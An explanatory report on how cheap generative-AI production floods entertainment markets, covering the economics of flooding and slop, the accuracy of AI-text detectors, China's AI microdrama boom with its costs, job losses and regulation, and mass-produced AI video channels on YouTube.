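# AI-generated video, streams, opinions and engagement at scale, and their effects on entertainment markets

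## Why cheap production leads to flooding, and how platforms pay for attention

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a short written instruction. These tools reached the general public in 2022, and people now use them to make novels, songs, illustrations, serial dramas for phones, live streams without a human host, and the comments and reviews that appear underneath. The cost of making such things used to limit their number, which rose when the cost fell. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted roughly 100,000 new English-language e-books a month on Amazon in early 2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. On some platforms, new machine-made items now outnumber human-made ones.

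The time people have for reading did not triple. Flooding happens when lower production costs increase the number of items on a platform far beyond what its audience can look at. How much of this material people watch, who earns from it and who loses work to it are separate questions, and the answers differ considerably between markets.

### Flooding and slop

Anyone with a platform's list of new releases can measure flooding by counting them, whether or not they are any good. Calling something "AI slop" is a judgement of its quality. The term usually means low-effort AI-generated content made in bulk to earn views or money. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025 and, according to Fortune (2025), defines it as "digital content of low quality that is produced usually in quantity" with AI.

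Professional editors can disagree about which texts are slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired copy-editors to read news articles and short answers to search queries, most of them AI-written. The three editors who did most of the work marked many of the same passages as bad, with 64% to 80% of the highlighted text overlapping, depending on the pair. But on whether a text as a whole was slop, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa runs low when a label is uncommon, but a statistic that corrects for this reached only 0.21 at most.

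Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will ever draw a firm boundary around slop. They instead offer three typical features: surface competence with little underneath, far less effort than the result would otherwise take, and suitability for mass production. They argue that slop meets a real demand, since people want more highly specific content than humans can afford to make for them. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and made the disagreement part of their definition, calling slop "audience-contested" content. One of their examples, a one-minute melodrama about a jilted ginger cat, had 186.5 million views. Because people disagree about what counts as slop, no one can measure its share of content, though the share of AI-generated items can be measured, at least in principle.

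### When a title is worth making

A producer releases a title when the chance of a hit (*p*) times the income from a hit (*R*) exceeds the cost (*C*). Economists call *p* × *R* > *C* an entry condition.

If a film costs $100,000 to make, and a hit earns $1 million while everything else earns nothing, the film is worth making when its chance of success is above 10%. If the cost falls to $10,000, the threshold drops to 1%. Scripts with a 5% or 2% chance, which a sensible producer would have rejected before, are now profitable on average.

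By the same arithmetic, a market can flood even if its audience doesn't grow. Suppose viewers support ten hits a year, which earn $10 million in total. At the old cost, producers can release 100 titles before the average title loses money. At the new cost, they can release 1,000. The number of hits and total spending stay the same, but the hit rate (the fraction of titles that become hits) falls from 10% to 1%.

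In real markets, a tenfold fall in cost does not necessarily bring ten times as many titles, because the supply of half-promising ideas can run short. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) studies recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 as recording and distribution went digital. It infers the cost of a release from the revenue a label could have expected from the least promising song on sale. By this estimate, the cost had to fall about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19, for the number of releases to triple.

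### How creators earn

The income side of the condition depends on who pays, and for what.

Under an advertising share, the platform sells advertisements around a video and passes part of the money to the video's maker. YouTube pays 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on a video's own page. Some platforms add bonuses for reach. Li and Banks note that TikTok's rewards programme requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days and pays mainly for virality. An advertising share suits bulk production because a video that cost almost nothing needs very few views to cover its cost.

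In a pro rata pool, by contrast, the service divides a fixed sum of revenue among rights holders in proportion to their share of all plays. Music streaming mostly works this way, as do parts of YouTube. YouTube pools each month's advertising revenue from Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, and allocates the creators' portion by views. Creators keep 45% of their allocation, and only channels with at least 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days take part. YouTube also puts 30% of net revenue from its paid Premium service into pools that it divides by watch time and views. In a pool, each play that one maker gains, real or fake, lowers the payment per play for everyone else. This system leads to streaming fraud, in which bots or paid accounts play tracks to collect royalties. *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an essay on AI music by the law firm Venable, attributes the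 main harm to the combination of automated content and automated plays, rather than to the existence of poor songs.

Viewers can pay streamers directly, through a monthly subscription or by buying virtual gifts (small animations that cost real money) during a live broadcast, and the platform keeps a cut. A few devoted viewers can bring in more of this income than a large indifferent crowd, so uploading a thousand items helps less than holding the attention of a hundred people.

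Finally, a platform may pay a fee or a guaranteed minimum for each series or film a studio delivers. The studio then profits if the payment exceeds its cost, whether or not the title is a hit, and the platform carries the risk. If these payments fall more slowly than production costs, studios will deliver as many titles as the platform agrees to buy.

### Who sees what, and for how long

Unlike a bookshop, an online platform doesn't have to remove one item to make room for another. Space in front of viewers is still limited, and recommendation systems allot it by ranking items for each user according to the response they predict. Li and Banks describe how these systems treat likes and shares as evidence that a user wants more of the same. Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, has said that the company treats AI content and human-made content alike in this respect. Users can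 press "Not interested", but research suggests that the button often has little effect, and bots can supply fake likes. When content is cheap to make, a producer can upload a thousand items to get a thousand chances of being recommended.

The time people spend watching video, meanwhile, hardly grows. *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the British media regulator Ofcom, reports that people watched an average of 4 hours 23 minutes of video a day at home in 2025, seven minutes less than the year before. The fall was partly because big sporting events had raised viewing in 2024. But viewing on video-sharing platforms such as YouTube and TikTok did not grow either. It stayed at 51 minutes a day, and fell by eight minutes among people aged 16 to 24.

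A survey by S&P Global (2026) found that British consumers spend 8.8 hours a day on video, listening and games combined, up from 6.7 in 2021, although their video hours fell from 4.8 to 4.6 in the last year. Growth of about 30% in four years is far too little to absorb a tripling of new titles, so one service's gains come largely from another. Sharecast News (2026), citing the research agency Digital i, reported that daily YouTube viewing across 20 countries rose from 87 to 99 minutes in 2025, while Netflix viewing fell from 100 to 93.

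### Three shares, and the trouble with counting

AI's presence in any of these markets can be measured in three ways. The share of supply is the fraction of newly released items that are AI-generated, the share of consumption is the fraction of views, plays or sales those items receive, and the share of money is the fraction of income they earn. These shares can differ widely. On a music service, for example, half of the day's new songs could be AI-generated but receive only one play in a hundred. If most of those plays were fraudulent and the service withheld payment for them, the share of money would be smaller still. Headlines usually quote the share of supply because it is the largest.

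A low share of consumption for AI works partly reflects how new they are, because audiences spend much of their time on old works, nearly all of them human-made. It is fairer to compare AI works with human works released in the same months.

Any estimate of the AI-generated share of supply depends on someone deciding which items are AI-generated. Uploaders can disclose it, but those who upload in bulk to cheat a royalty pool have good reason not to. For text, researchers use detectors. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine writing. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much that varies through the text, since language models tend to choose predictable words.

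A detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or pass AI writing as human (a false negative). Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from BFI, the university's economics institute, reports that Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source tools mislabelled up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth adds that even the commercial tools lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, which makes short product reviews harder to check.

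The research group Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages by human authors and on passages by three leading AI models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models were given a plain request, the detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages. When the models first saw five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. Most of the missed passages were scientific prose, and few were fiction.

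Errors of this size distort a market-wide estimate but don't make it useless. If 600 of 1,000 new books are AI-written, a detector that misses 15% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will report 526, or 53%. A detector that misses the same share but wrongly flags 78% of human-written books will report 822, or 82%.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through the AI detector Pangram and counted every book not rated fully human as AI (under 5% were mixed). They also estimated the AI share without a detector. Monthly releases have risen from 100,000 to 300,000 since 2022, so if AI explains all the growth, two thirds of releases are AI. Pangram found a little over 60% in 2025. This is good evidence for books, but it does not carry over to songs or video, where the counts depend on different tools, often the platform's own.

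### More good works, or more haystack

Joel Waldfogel's work on digitisation, which predates generative AI, gives a hopeful account of how a flood of new titles affects audiences and makers. Producers cannot predict hits, and about one new film in ten succeeds commercially. If producers could tell in advance which one, cheaper production would add only titles worse than the worst already on sale. Because they can't, some of the projects that high costs kept out would have been hits, so lower costs lead to more hits.

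Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated this effect in terms of consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. A reader who would have given $10 for a book priced at $4 gains $6. Using 2011 sales of digital songs, they estimated what Americans would have lost if the least promising two thirds of that year's new songs had never come out. The loss was about $10 million with realistic forecasting, which explained about a third of the variation in songs' appeal, and about $0.5 million with perfect foresight. Both sums are tiny beside a $7 billion market. The ratio between them falls from nearly 20 to under 8 if forecasts explain 43% of the variation instead of 32%, so the direction of the result is more secure than its size.

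AI complicates the argument because it changes the quality of titles as well as their number. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 titles before AI and a million after, with average quality half a standard deviation lower. Their example implies that the 20,000th-best title rises from 1.28 to 1.55 standard deviations above the old average, while the 100th-best falls slightly, from 3.29 to 3.22. The 100th-best title gets worse only because the example replaces the old titles with new ones. If AI titles were added to an unchanged stock of human work, the title at every rank would be at least as good as before.

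A flood of new titles can do harm in two ways. People may fail to find the good ones, or the makers of the good ones may stop producing them. Standard models of consumer surplus leave out the work of finding good titles. In the simplest one that Reimers and Waldfogel describe, surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the appeal of each title. Every title adds a positive term, so a longer list can never lower surplus. Waldfogel argued earlier, in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, that more releases help consumers "if they can sift through the offerings". Music listeners apparently could, since new artists and independent labels took a growing share of the best-selling releases.

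*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the flood of AI content as a kind of pollution, because adding an item costs its producer almost nothing while the clutter burdens everyone else. Economists call the extra effort of finding things congestion. Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu modelled it for content platforms. According to *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators*, the University of Florida's summary of their study, middling AI content clogs recommendation systems and leaves both audiences and professionals worse off. Clear labels would ease the harm, and in the model, AI tools that reach expert quality can benefit both groups.

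Congestion also drives out makers whose expected return falls below their costs. If an illustrator's chance of being noticed halves and her costs have not fallen, the next picture may no longer be worth making. The early evidence is split. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that illustrators on the art site Pixiv cut their uploads most where the most AI images had arrived. Reimers and Waldfogel, however, found that authors on Amazon who were already active before the flood went on to publish more.

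## China's microdramas: a market where most new titles are made by AI

Actors and camera crews in China's microdrama business were out of work within weeks, unlike Amazon's authors. A microdrama is a serial made for phones, often with 80 or 100 vertical episodes of about one to two minutes each. Common plots involve domineering bosses, sweet romance, time travel, or a wronged character who is reborn and makes a comeback. The business was worth about 100 billion yuan in 2025 (roughly $15 billion, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar), nearly twice the takings of Chinese cinemas, according to *2025年微短剧行业数据报告*, an annual survey by the analytics firm DataEye.

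### Hengdian before and after Seedance

The boom centred on Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province with a huge studio complex. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly reported from the town in *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026) that crews shot 4,016 microdramas there in 2025, with more than 70 in production on an average day. Pay rose with demand. In November 2023 a lead actor earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, and by 2025 one ambitious production was paying its leads 70,000 to keep them from going to another crew. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report, that about 690,000 people worked directly in microdramas in 2025.

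Part of the money came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. ByteDance also runs Hongguo, a free microdrama app funded by advertising. To fill the app, it guaranteed contractors a minimum payment for each live-action title, plus a share of revenue. An AI-written summary published with *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), a cover story in the business magazine Caixin, says this cost 2.5 billion yuan in 2025, with guarantees of 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title. Both figures are doubtful, because the summary's timeline of the microdrama industry also includes an unrelated IMF loan to Ukraine.

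In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model. AI microdramas already existed, but mostly in the style of animated comics. Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026) reports that the new generation of models made highly realistic shows possible without actors or sets. The best-known models of 2024 could generate a few seconds of video at a time. By 2026, according to China Economic Times' *新质策源导刊丨AI微短剧“效率陷阱”* (2026), several Chinese models could produce more than 15 minutes with a basic narrative thread. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that Disney and Paramount sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters over copied characters. Producers in China adopted the model anyway, and a trade column cited by Xu (2026) in *AI Made 94% of China's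 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* put its reach among them at about 95%.

Soon after the release, Hongguo withdrew its guarantees from many live-action projects, and by early March the news was trending on Chinese social media. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, replied that the company was adjusting the guarantee system and would keep strengthening its investment in live action. *AI Simulated Human Dramas on the Brink of Explosion* quotes Hongguo's editor-in-chief, Le Li, telling a conference on 13 March that AI had not reduced the app's spending on live action. Contractors gave a different account. According to Dương, in *Actor faces job loss risk due to AI short film trend*, Hongguo now either offered live-action projects only a share of revenue or bought them much more selectively, and people in the industry said that orders had halved.

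Studio bases lost crews at about the same time. Ma (2026), in *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*, visited a base in Xi'an where seven or eight crews used to film at once. In March there were two, one of which had signed an annual contract at about 40% below the standard rent. At bases in Zhengzhou, managers could go half a day without seeing a crew. By the summer, Wang (2026), in *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？*, found fewer crews at Hengdian than three years earlier, before the height of the boom. In early November, Caixin reported in a picture story that nearly 80% of Hengdian's sound stages were vacant, though cinema was also in a slump by then, and some of those stages would probably have been empty without AI.

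The cost of AI production and the terms of payment had changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. China Economic Times puts the revenue from 10,000 plays at 5 to 25 yuan, down from 30 to 100 in the early days. At the current rate, a live-action series that costs 400,000 yuan and has no guarantee needs between 160 million and 800 million plays to recover its cost, while an AI series that costs 50,000 yuan needs between 20 million and 100 million. Losing the guarantee would have hurt mid-budget live action even without Seedance, but Seedance gave contractors something to switch to.

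### Costs per title and per minute

Estimates of how much AI cuts production costs range from about two thirds to nine tenths. Gizmodo's *As That Whole ‘Tilly Norwood’ Thing Peters Out* cites a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK that AI dramas from Manghe, a company in Wuhan, cost a third as much as filmed ones and take a fifth of the time to make. Yicai's business news report *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026) describes a studio that spent 70,000 to 80,000 yuan on each title.

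| Estimate | Live action (yuan) | AI (yuan) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an producer, 80-episode series | over 400,000 | just over 100,000 | Ma |
| Trade column, 100-minute title | 500,000 to 1 million | 50,000 to 100,000 | Xu |
| Jiangyou Wenhua, an AI studio, with typical live-action budgets | over 100,000 to over 1 million | 70,000 to 80,000 | Yicai |

More than 300,000 of the Xi'an producer's 400,000 yuan went to actors' pay, which AI cuts to almost nothing. With AI, three to five people do in five to ten days what took a crew of dozens a month or more.

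The trade column's figures work out to 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a minute for a 100-minute live-action title and 500 to 1,000 for an AI one. Competition has since pushed prices lower. China Economic Times reports that assembly-line AI work now sells for a few hundred yuan a minute, while the most polished AI titles still cost tens of thousands. According to Caixin's AI-written summary, contractors have cut their price from 800–1,000 yuan a minute to 200, which is consistent with the China Economic Times figure for assembly-line work.

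Some of the lowest reported costs for AI dramas are wrong. Early in 2026, a story spread that three people had made the AI drama *Huo Qubing* in 48 hours for 3,000 yuan and drawn 500 million plays. Its director, Yang Hanhan, then said that the 3,000 yuan covered only computing and that the other numbers were far from accurate. Comparing the costs of AI and filmed series also means treating them as the same product. Xinmin Weekly reported that Wang Jingyi, a producer in Shanghai, reviewed two AI dramas in May and wanted to ask for changes at every second. Faces gradually changed until they resembled real stars, and a character standing close by could be far away a moment later.

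### Half a million titles

China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, counted nearly 550,000 new microdramas in the first ten months of 2026, or about 1,800 a day. That is close to 17 times the total for all of 2025. Caixin's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) reports that the regulator's head, Cao Shumin, announced the figure on 4 November and said more than 94% were AI dramas. In October 2025, Douyin was adding 1,000 AI titles a month, according to Yicai.

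Figures from the China Netcasting Services Association, a trade association, don't fit the 94% share. The association counted about 128,000 titles in the first quarter, of which 122,000 (95%) were AI-made, and 239,000 in the second, of which 153,000 (64%) were. The first-half total is 275,000 AI titles out of 367,000, or 75%. Xu calculated that even if every title released after June was AI-made, the AI share of the regulator's ten-month total could reach only 83%. On the same assumption, a 94% share would require about 334,000 AI titles in the first half, 59,000 more than the association counted.

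If taken literally, the association's figures also imply that the number of titles made without AI rose from about 6,000 in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second. That would be more than twice as many as the whole industry released in 2025, in months when studios were half empty. A change in definition is far more likely. Xu suspects the discrepancy comes from animated "comic dramas", which one body may count as AI dramas while the other may not, or may have stopped doing so. Xu found no published definition from either body.

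The AI share of supply is between 75% and 95%, depending on what counts as AI. Even by the association's lower count, there were about eight times as many AI titles in six months as microdramas of all kinds in 2025.

### Few of them found an audience

The association also reported that AI dramas received 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter, when they made up over 95% of new titles. Nobody has said what a core play is. In DataEye's figures for the period around the Spring Festival, AI titles outnumbered live-action ones by about 50 to 1, but live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays in total. That gives AI titles 3.8% of plays, which may not be independent confirmation of the association's 4%, because both numbers could come from the same data. Seedance 2.0 had also been out for only part of the quarter, so the 4% is a poor guide to how AI titles did in the autumn.

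Hit rates cover a longer period. DataEye counts a title as a hit at 100 million plays.

- Of the 127,800 AI dramas and animated shows on offer at the end of February, fewer than 150 had passed that mark (0.1%), according to an industry report quoted by Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers*.
- Of the 44,200 AI dramas added to Douyin in April, 267 did (0.6%).
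- Of the 221,900 AI and comic dramas added to Douyin in the first half of the year, 1,055 did (0.47%).

The rise in the hit rate from 0.1% to 0.6% probably reflects better models, but perhaps also a different set of titles. By November the rate was similar. Zhang (2026), in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*, quotes Huang Qiang of the technology company Kunlun Tech, who counted about 2,450 hits among the year's first 490,000 microdramas, or 0.5%.

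Whether this hit rate is profitable depends on the cost per hit. At 50,000 yuan a title and a hit rate of 0.47%, makers produce about 213 AI titles for every hit and spend about 10.6 million yuan on them. At 500,000 yuan a title, live action has the same cost per hit if 4.7% of titles, or about one in 21, become hits. If AI titles cost only 20,000 yuan, their cost per hit falls to 4.3 million yuan, and live action needs a hit rate of nearly 12% to match it.

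The Spring Festival figures suggest that live action could reach 4.7%, though whether it does is unknown. Live-action titles averaged about 1,250 times as many plays as AI titles, for roughly ten times the money. But there were few live-action titles in early 2026, and Hongguo had picked many of them in advance and paid for them, so half a million filmed series would not have done nearly as well per title.

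At 5 to 25 yuan per 10,000 plays, a hit with 100 million plays earns 50,000 to 250,000 yuan. That pays for one to five titles, far short of the 10.6 million yuan that 213 titles cost. The gap narrows somewhat because some near misses cover their costs and a few series earn far more than one that just reaches 100 million plays. DataEye puts break-even at 50 million plays, which fits these rates, and fewer than 1.3% of AI titles get there. By the entry condition, most of these shows should not have been made. Peng Kan, a lecturer at Beijing Normal University, told China Economic Times that many makers hope to spread their costs over a large number of titles and keep the difference between platform subsidies and what they spend, but that very few succeed.

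The share of money is the least certain of the three. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports DataEye's forecast that AI microdramas will be worth 40 billion yuan in 2026, about a third of a total market that the firm expects to exceed 120 billion. That is hard to reconcile with AI's 4% share of plays. The 40 billion may include animated comics, a category in which AI leads. According to Gizmodo, the Financial Times found that 89 of the top 100 animated titles on Douyin in May were AI-generated.

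### Who earned and who lost

ByteDance earned money from both the viewing and the production of microdramas. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells access to its models and, by Xu's count, takes about three quarters of the revenue from China's non-text AI models. Computing makes up about 35% of the cost of an AI microdrama, according to the trade association's guide. On a 50,000-yuan title, the vendor receives 17,500 yuan whether or not anyone watches. This is why Xu thinks a real limit on output would hurt the model vendors well before viewers noticed. Kuaishou, a rival video company, earned more than 650 million yuan from its Kling model in the first quarter.

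Hongguo is at the other end. In September it had about 203 million daily users, more than China's four main long-video services (iQiyi, Youku, Tencent Video and Mango TV) combined. Peng argues that because viewers pay nothing, Hongguo has become the only buyer, and a maker's income depends on how the platform allots traffic and shares revenue. Makers often have to buy promotion to get viewers, too. A DataEye executive estimated that production costs had fallen by about 90% while the cost of traffic had more than doubled, so much of what AI saved went on advertising. The executive also estimated that returns across the industry had shrunk by over half.

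A few small teams did very well. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* follows five modern soldiers who land in around the eleventh century with rifles, a medical kit and little fuel. It premiered on 22 August, and by mid-November it had run to ten seasons and 1,000 episodes, with more than 4 billion views. At the usual rates, 4 billion views would bring in 2 million to 10 million yuan. Its six makers include a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, and the lead planner, aged 54, only began teaching himself AI video in March. Less popular hits earn much less. One person made the science-fiction series *Guixu* for about 200,000 yuan. At the same rates, its 100 million views would bring in 50,000 to 250,000 yuan, so it may not have covered its cost.

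Most newcomers lost money. The number of active production contractors fell from 1,216 to 698 in the first quarter, and China Economic Times reports that more than nine in ten AI microdrama companies were operating at a loss. Success is also hard to sustain because AI hits can be copied quickly. Feng Jun, a producer interviewed by Lv and colleagues, said that copying a live-action hit takes at least half a month, while anyone with enough computing power can replicate an AI one in a day or two.

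The evidence on actors and crews comes from interviews and empty stages, and the Peking University figure of 690,000 jobs predates the change. Xu Peng shot nearly ten microdramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival, and a company had promised him two more. In March it laid off staff, cancelled more than half of its live-action projects and turned several of the scripts over to AI. He went home to Pingdu, in Shandong, and returned to selling vegetables at country markets. He has since turned down a few live-action offers with smaller budgets and shorter schedules. Wang Jingyi's company started more than ten shoots in a single month in 2025. In May 2026 she had none, and her only work was reviewing two AI dramas.

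Ma reports that Wang Benzhi lost a new job as a production manager before his first day because the company had dropped live action. Background actors near Hengdian told NHK that they had lost almost all their work, or that pay was now low. Other performers now work by having a studio record their faces and movements for later digital use, and one children's television host told the Financial Times that she was more or less forced into it.

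Live-action microdramas are still being made. In June Hongguo announced a "thousand titles" plan to support them, and Wang Jingyi's prospects improved. Mid-budget shows are under the most pressure, and AI series have replaced many of them.

### The claim about older viewers

Critics often describe microdramas as addictive, and sometimes say that older people are the most hooked. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second. Caixin's AI-written summary, a weak source, describes the core audience as people over 40 in smaller cities who care mainly about a story's emotional pull, and adds that the wider range of genres in AI shows attracts younger viewers. It doesn't cover how compulsively any of them watch. Microdramas have more than 850 million users in China, so the audience must include many younger people.

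Complaints about lost time are common at every age. *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) quotes a popular comment on the social network Weibo that calls short dramas "highly addictive". Some platforms also had a feature that paid people cash for viewing time. These designs are not specific to AI, but a cheap supply of new episodes may make them work better, since *Armed into the Song Dynasty* could add 100 episodes a week. The authorities have given extra protection to children, through a special mode and stricter review, but not to the elderly.

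### Labels, removals and the December campaign

The first rules specifically for microdramas took effect on 1 September 2026. They require makers and broadcasters who use AI to display a prominent notice in every episode (Chen, 2026, *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*). At a press conference that month, Wang Xiaoliang, who heads the regulator's online video department, called live-action dramas the main force in quality work and promised them money and their own section on the platforms. He also said that platforms had taken down 68,000 microdramas in 2026, over 90% of them AI-made. AI titles were also over 90% of releases, so these figures don't show that they were more likely to be removed than other titles.

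The labels did not slow production. According to the regulator's totals, output averaged about 54,000 titles a month through August and about 60,000 a month in September and October. In November, officials said their policy was to support live action and regulate AI, keeping the volume of AI titles steady while raising their quality.

On 1 December the regulator announced eight measures, which People's Daily's *广电总局部署微短剧专项治理* (2026) sets out:

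1. Remove harmful and vulgar dramas, including those that glorify wealth or violence.
2. Greatly reduce the share of formulaic plots, such as domineering bosses, rebirth, comebacks, sweet romance and time travel, and stop recommendation systems from favouring them.
3. Protect minors, with stricter review of children's dramas.
4. Prevent compulsive viewing: end cash for watching by the end of the year and remind viewers more often to take a break.
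5. Make individuals upload through a dedicated channel, with review of everything they submit.
6. Have a person review every title before release, and deal with older titles too.
7. Check that platforms hold the right licences.
8. Increase penalties, including public criticism and a halt to new episodes.

None of the eight rules mentions AI, but they will mostly affect AI titles because most titles are made by AI. The rule against recycled plots will also restrict studios that make a series in three days more than others.

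Human reviewers could watch every new title, even at this scale. With about 2,000 new titles a day at 100 minutes each, watching each day's releases once would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of a little over 400 people on eight-hour days. That number would multiply if several platforms reviewed the same title, but it would remain small for companies of this size. Judging whether a plot is too formulaic will be harder than finding the staff.

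The regulator also gave its removal totals for the year: 195,000 for harmful or vulgar content, 280,000 for formulaic works and 42,000 for stolen faces or voices. *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) added up the first two and reported nearly 500,000 microdramas removed. But People's Daily gives the totals in *buci*, which counts instances, so a drama taken down by three platforms can count three times. The number of different dramas removed is probably much lower. The totals also can't be compared directly with the September figure of 68,000, which counts titles.

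Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent whom Landymore quotes, thinks the new development is that the state is regulating how platforms win and hold their users, as well as what the dramas contain. Viewers soon noticed the effects. On 3 December, a hashtag about dramas that had disappeared from Hongguo while people were still watching them drew wide attention on Chinese social media, according to Global Times' *China's new regulation keeps micro-drama boom going, not fizzling out* (2026). Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer, thinks platforms that remove a drama should have to name the episodes, the scenes and the rule involved. He pointed out that a rich character does not prove that a story promotes materialism.

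## YouTube: channels that mass-produce AI videos

Anyone can upload a video to YouTube for free, whereas makers of Chinese microdramas depend on a platform to buy or promote their shows. A YouTube channel with enough viewers can join the Partner Program, which pays it a share of advertising revenue. Some channel owners now use AI to make and upload videos in bulk, and rely for income on the few that the recommendation system promotes.

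### How a bulk channel works

The channel owner first picks a format that can be repeated indefinitely, such as nursery rhymes with animals or news bulletins about a collapsing city. A language model writes the scripts, a synthetic voice reads them, an image or video generator makes the visuals, and the owner adds a striking title and thumbnail. Creator Handbook, a site for online creators, describes the usual result as AI voiceovers and stock images with simple text and nearly identical scripts. People in the business call such videos "faceless" because no presenter appears.

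The owner of such a channel uploads many videos and makes more of whatever succeeds. In the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion on children's media, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky summarised the advice YouTubers give each other: "Just make them at scale and something will trend." Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the same panel that some AI channels release thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might release a few.

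A new channel earns nothing until it has an audience, so some owners convert an old channel instead. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) tracked 1.4 million YouTube channels from January to March 2025. About 10,200 changed their handle (public username), and a language model classed 3,584 of those as repurposed, with 44 million subscribers in total. The count includes channels that don't use AI, but repurposing could also give mass producers of AI videos an existing subscriber base.

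### Kitten clips and histories for sleep

Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, a 2025 story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports what one creator earns. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, runs FUNTASTIC YT, where an animated kitten and his muscular father have brief, silly misadventures, such as the father getting stuck up to his neck in a pool of rainbow slime. Garilao designs the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with Kling and finishes one or two clips a day, spending an hour or two on each. In May, his best month, he earned $9,000, more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expects after college.

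If he kept to that routine in May, he worked between 31 and 124 hours, which comes to $73 to $290 an hour. But May was unusual because he had added characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular family of AI-generated creatures that includes a shark in Nike trainers. He credits the trend for much of the money.

Other channels make videos for people who are falling asleep. *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube*, from the technology site 404 Media, describes how its writer woke at about 3 a.m. when the narrator of a history video broke off into a long electronic shriek. The two-hour video, from a channel called Sleepless Historian, had 2.3 million views. The following night, his YouTube homepage was full of similar channels, with names like Boring History Bites and The Snoozetorian. Almost all of their videos ran for more than three hours, and one channel had been streaming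 its histories around the clock for weeks.

The length probably brings in more money, because a three-hour video has room for many more advertisements than a kitten clip, and sleeping listeners don't skip them. It also collects hours of watch time, which count towards payments from YouTube's Premium pool. In February 2026 YouTube announced that it would lower the limit on the number of live streams a channel can run at once, but this doesn't stop a single stream from running for weeks.

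### Kapwing's count, and how far to trust it

The most quoted measurement of these channels is the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. Using data from October 2025, Kapwing's researchers went through the 100 top trending channels in every country, about 15,000 in all, and identified the AI slop channels by hand. The Guardian reported that 278 channels worldwide showed only slop, with a combined total of about 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year.

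Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were "brainrot", Kapwing's term for compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often AI-made.

The income figure is the weakest. Kapwing took it from Social Blade, a site that tracks public channel statistics and has no access to the channels' accounts. Social Blade estimates income by multiplying views by a standard rate, so the two highest earners on the list both work out at about $2 per thousand views. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a monkey in human situations, was first with $4.25 million a year and 2.07 billion views. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom was second with $4.04 million and 2.02 billion. Social Blade's rate ranges from $0.25 to $4 per thousand views, and Kapwing used the midpoint. Using the ends of the range instead would put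 the $117 million estimate anywhere from $14 million to $220 million.

Earnings from Garilao's channel suggest that the low end is more accurate for short clips. At $2 per thousand, its nearly 500 million views would have earned him about $1 million. Twelve months at his May earnings would have brought in $108,000, or 22 cents per thousand views. At that rate, Bandar Apna Dost would earn about $450,000 a year. One channel is weak evidence for correcting the estimate, and some of his views may have come before he could earn from them, but the gap between $2 and 22 cents is large.

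Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, reports that Fairplay found top AI slop channels aimed at children earning over $4.25 million a year. This figure is almost certainly Kapwing's estimate for the monkey channel, repeated without its caveats.

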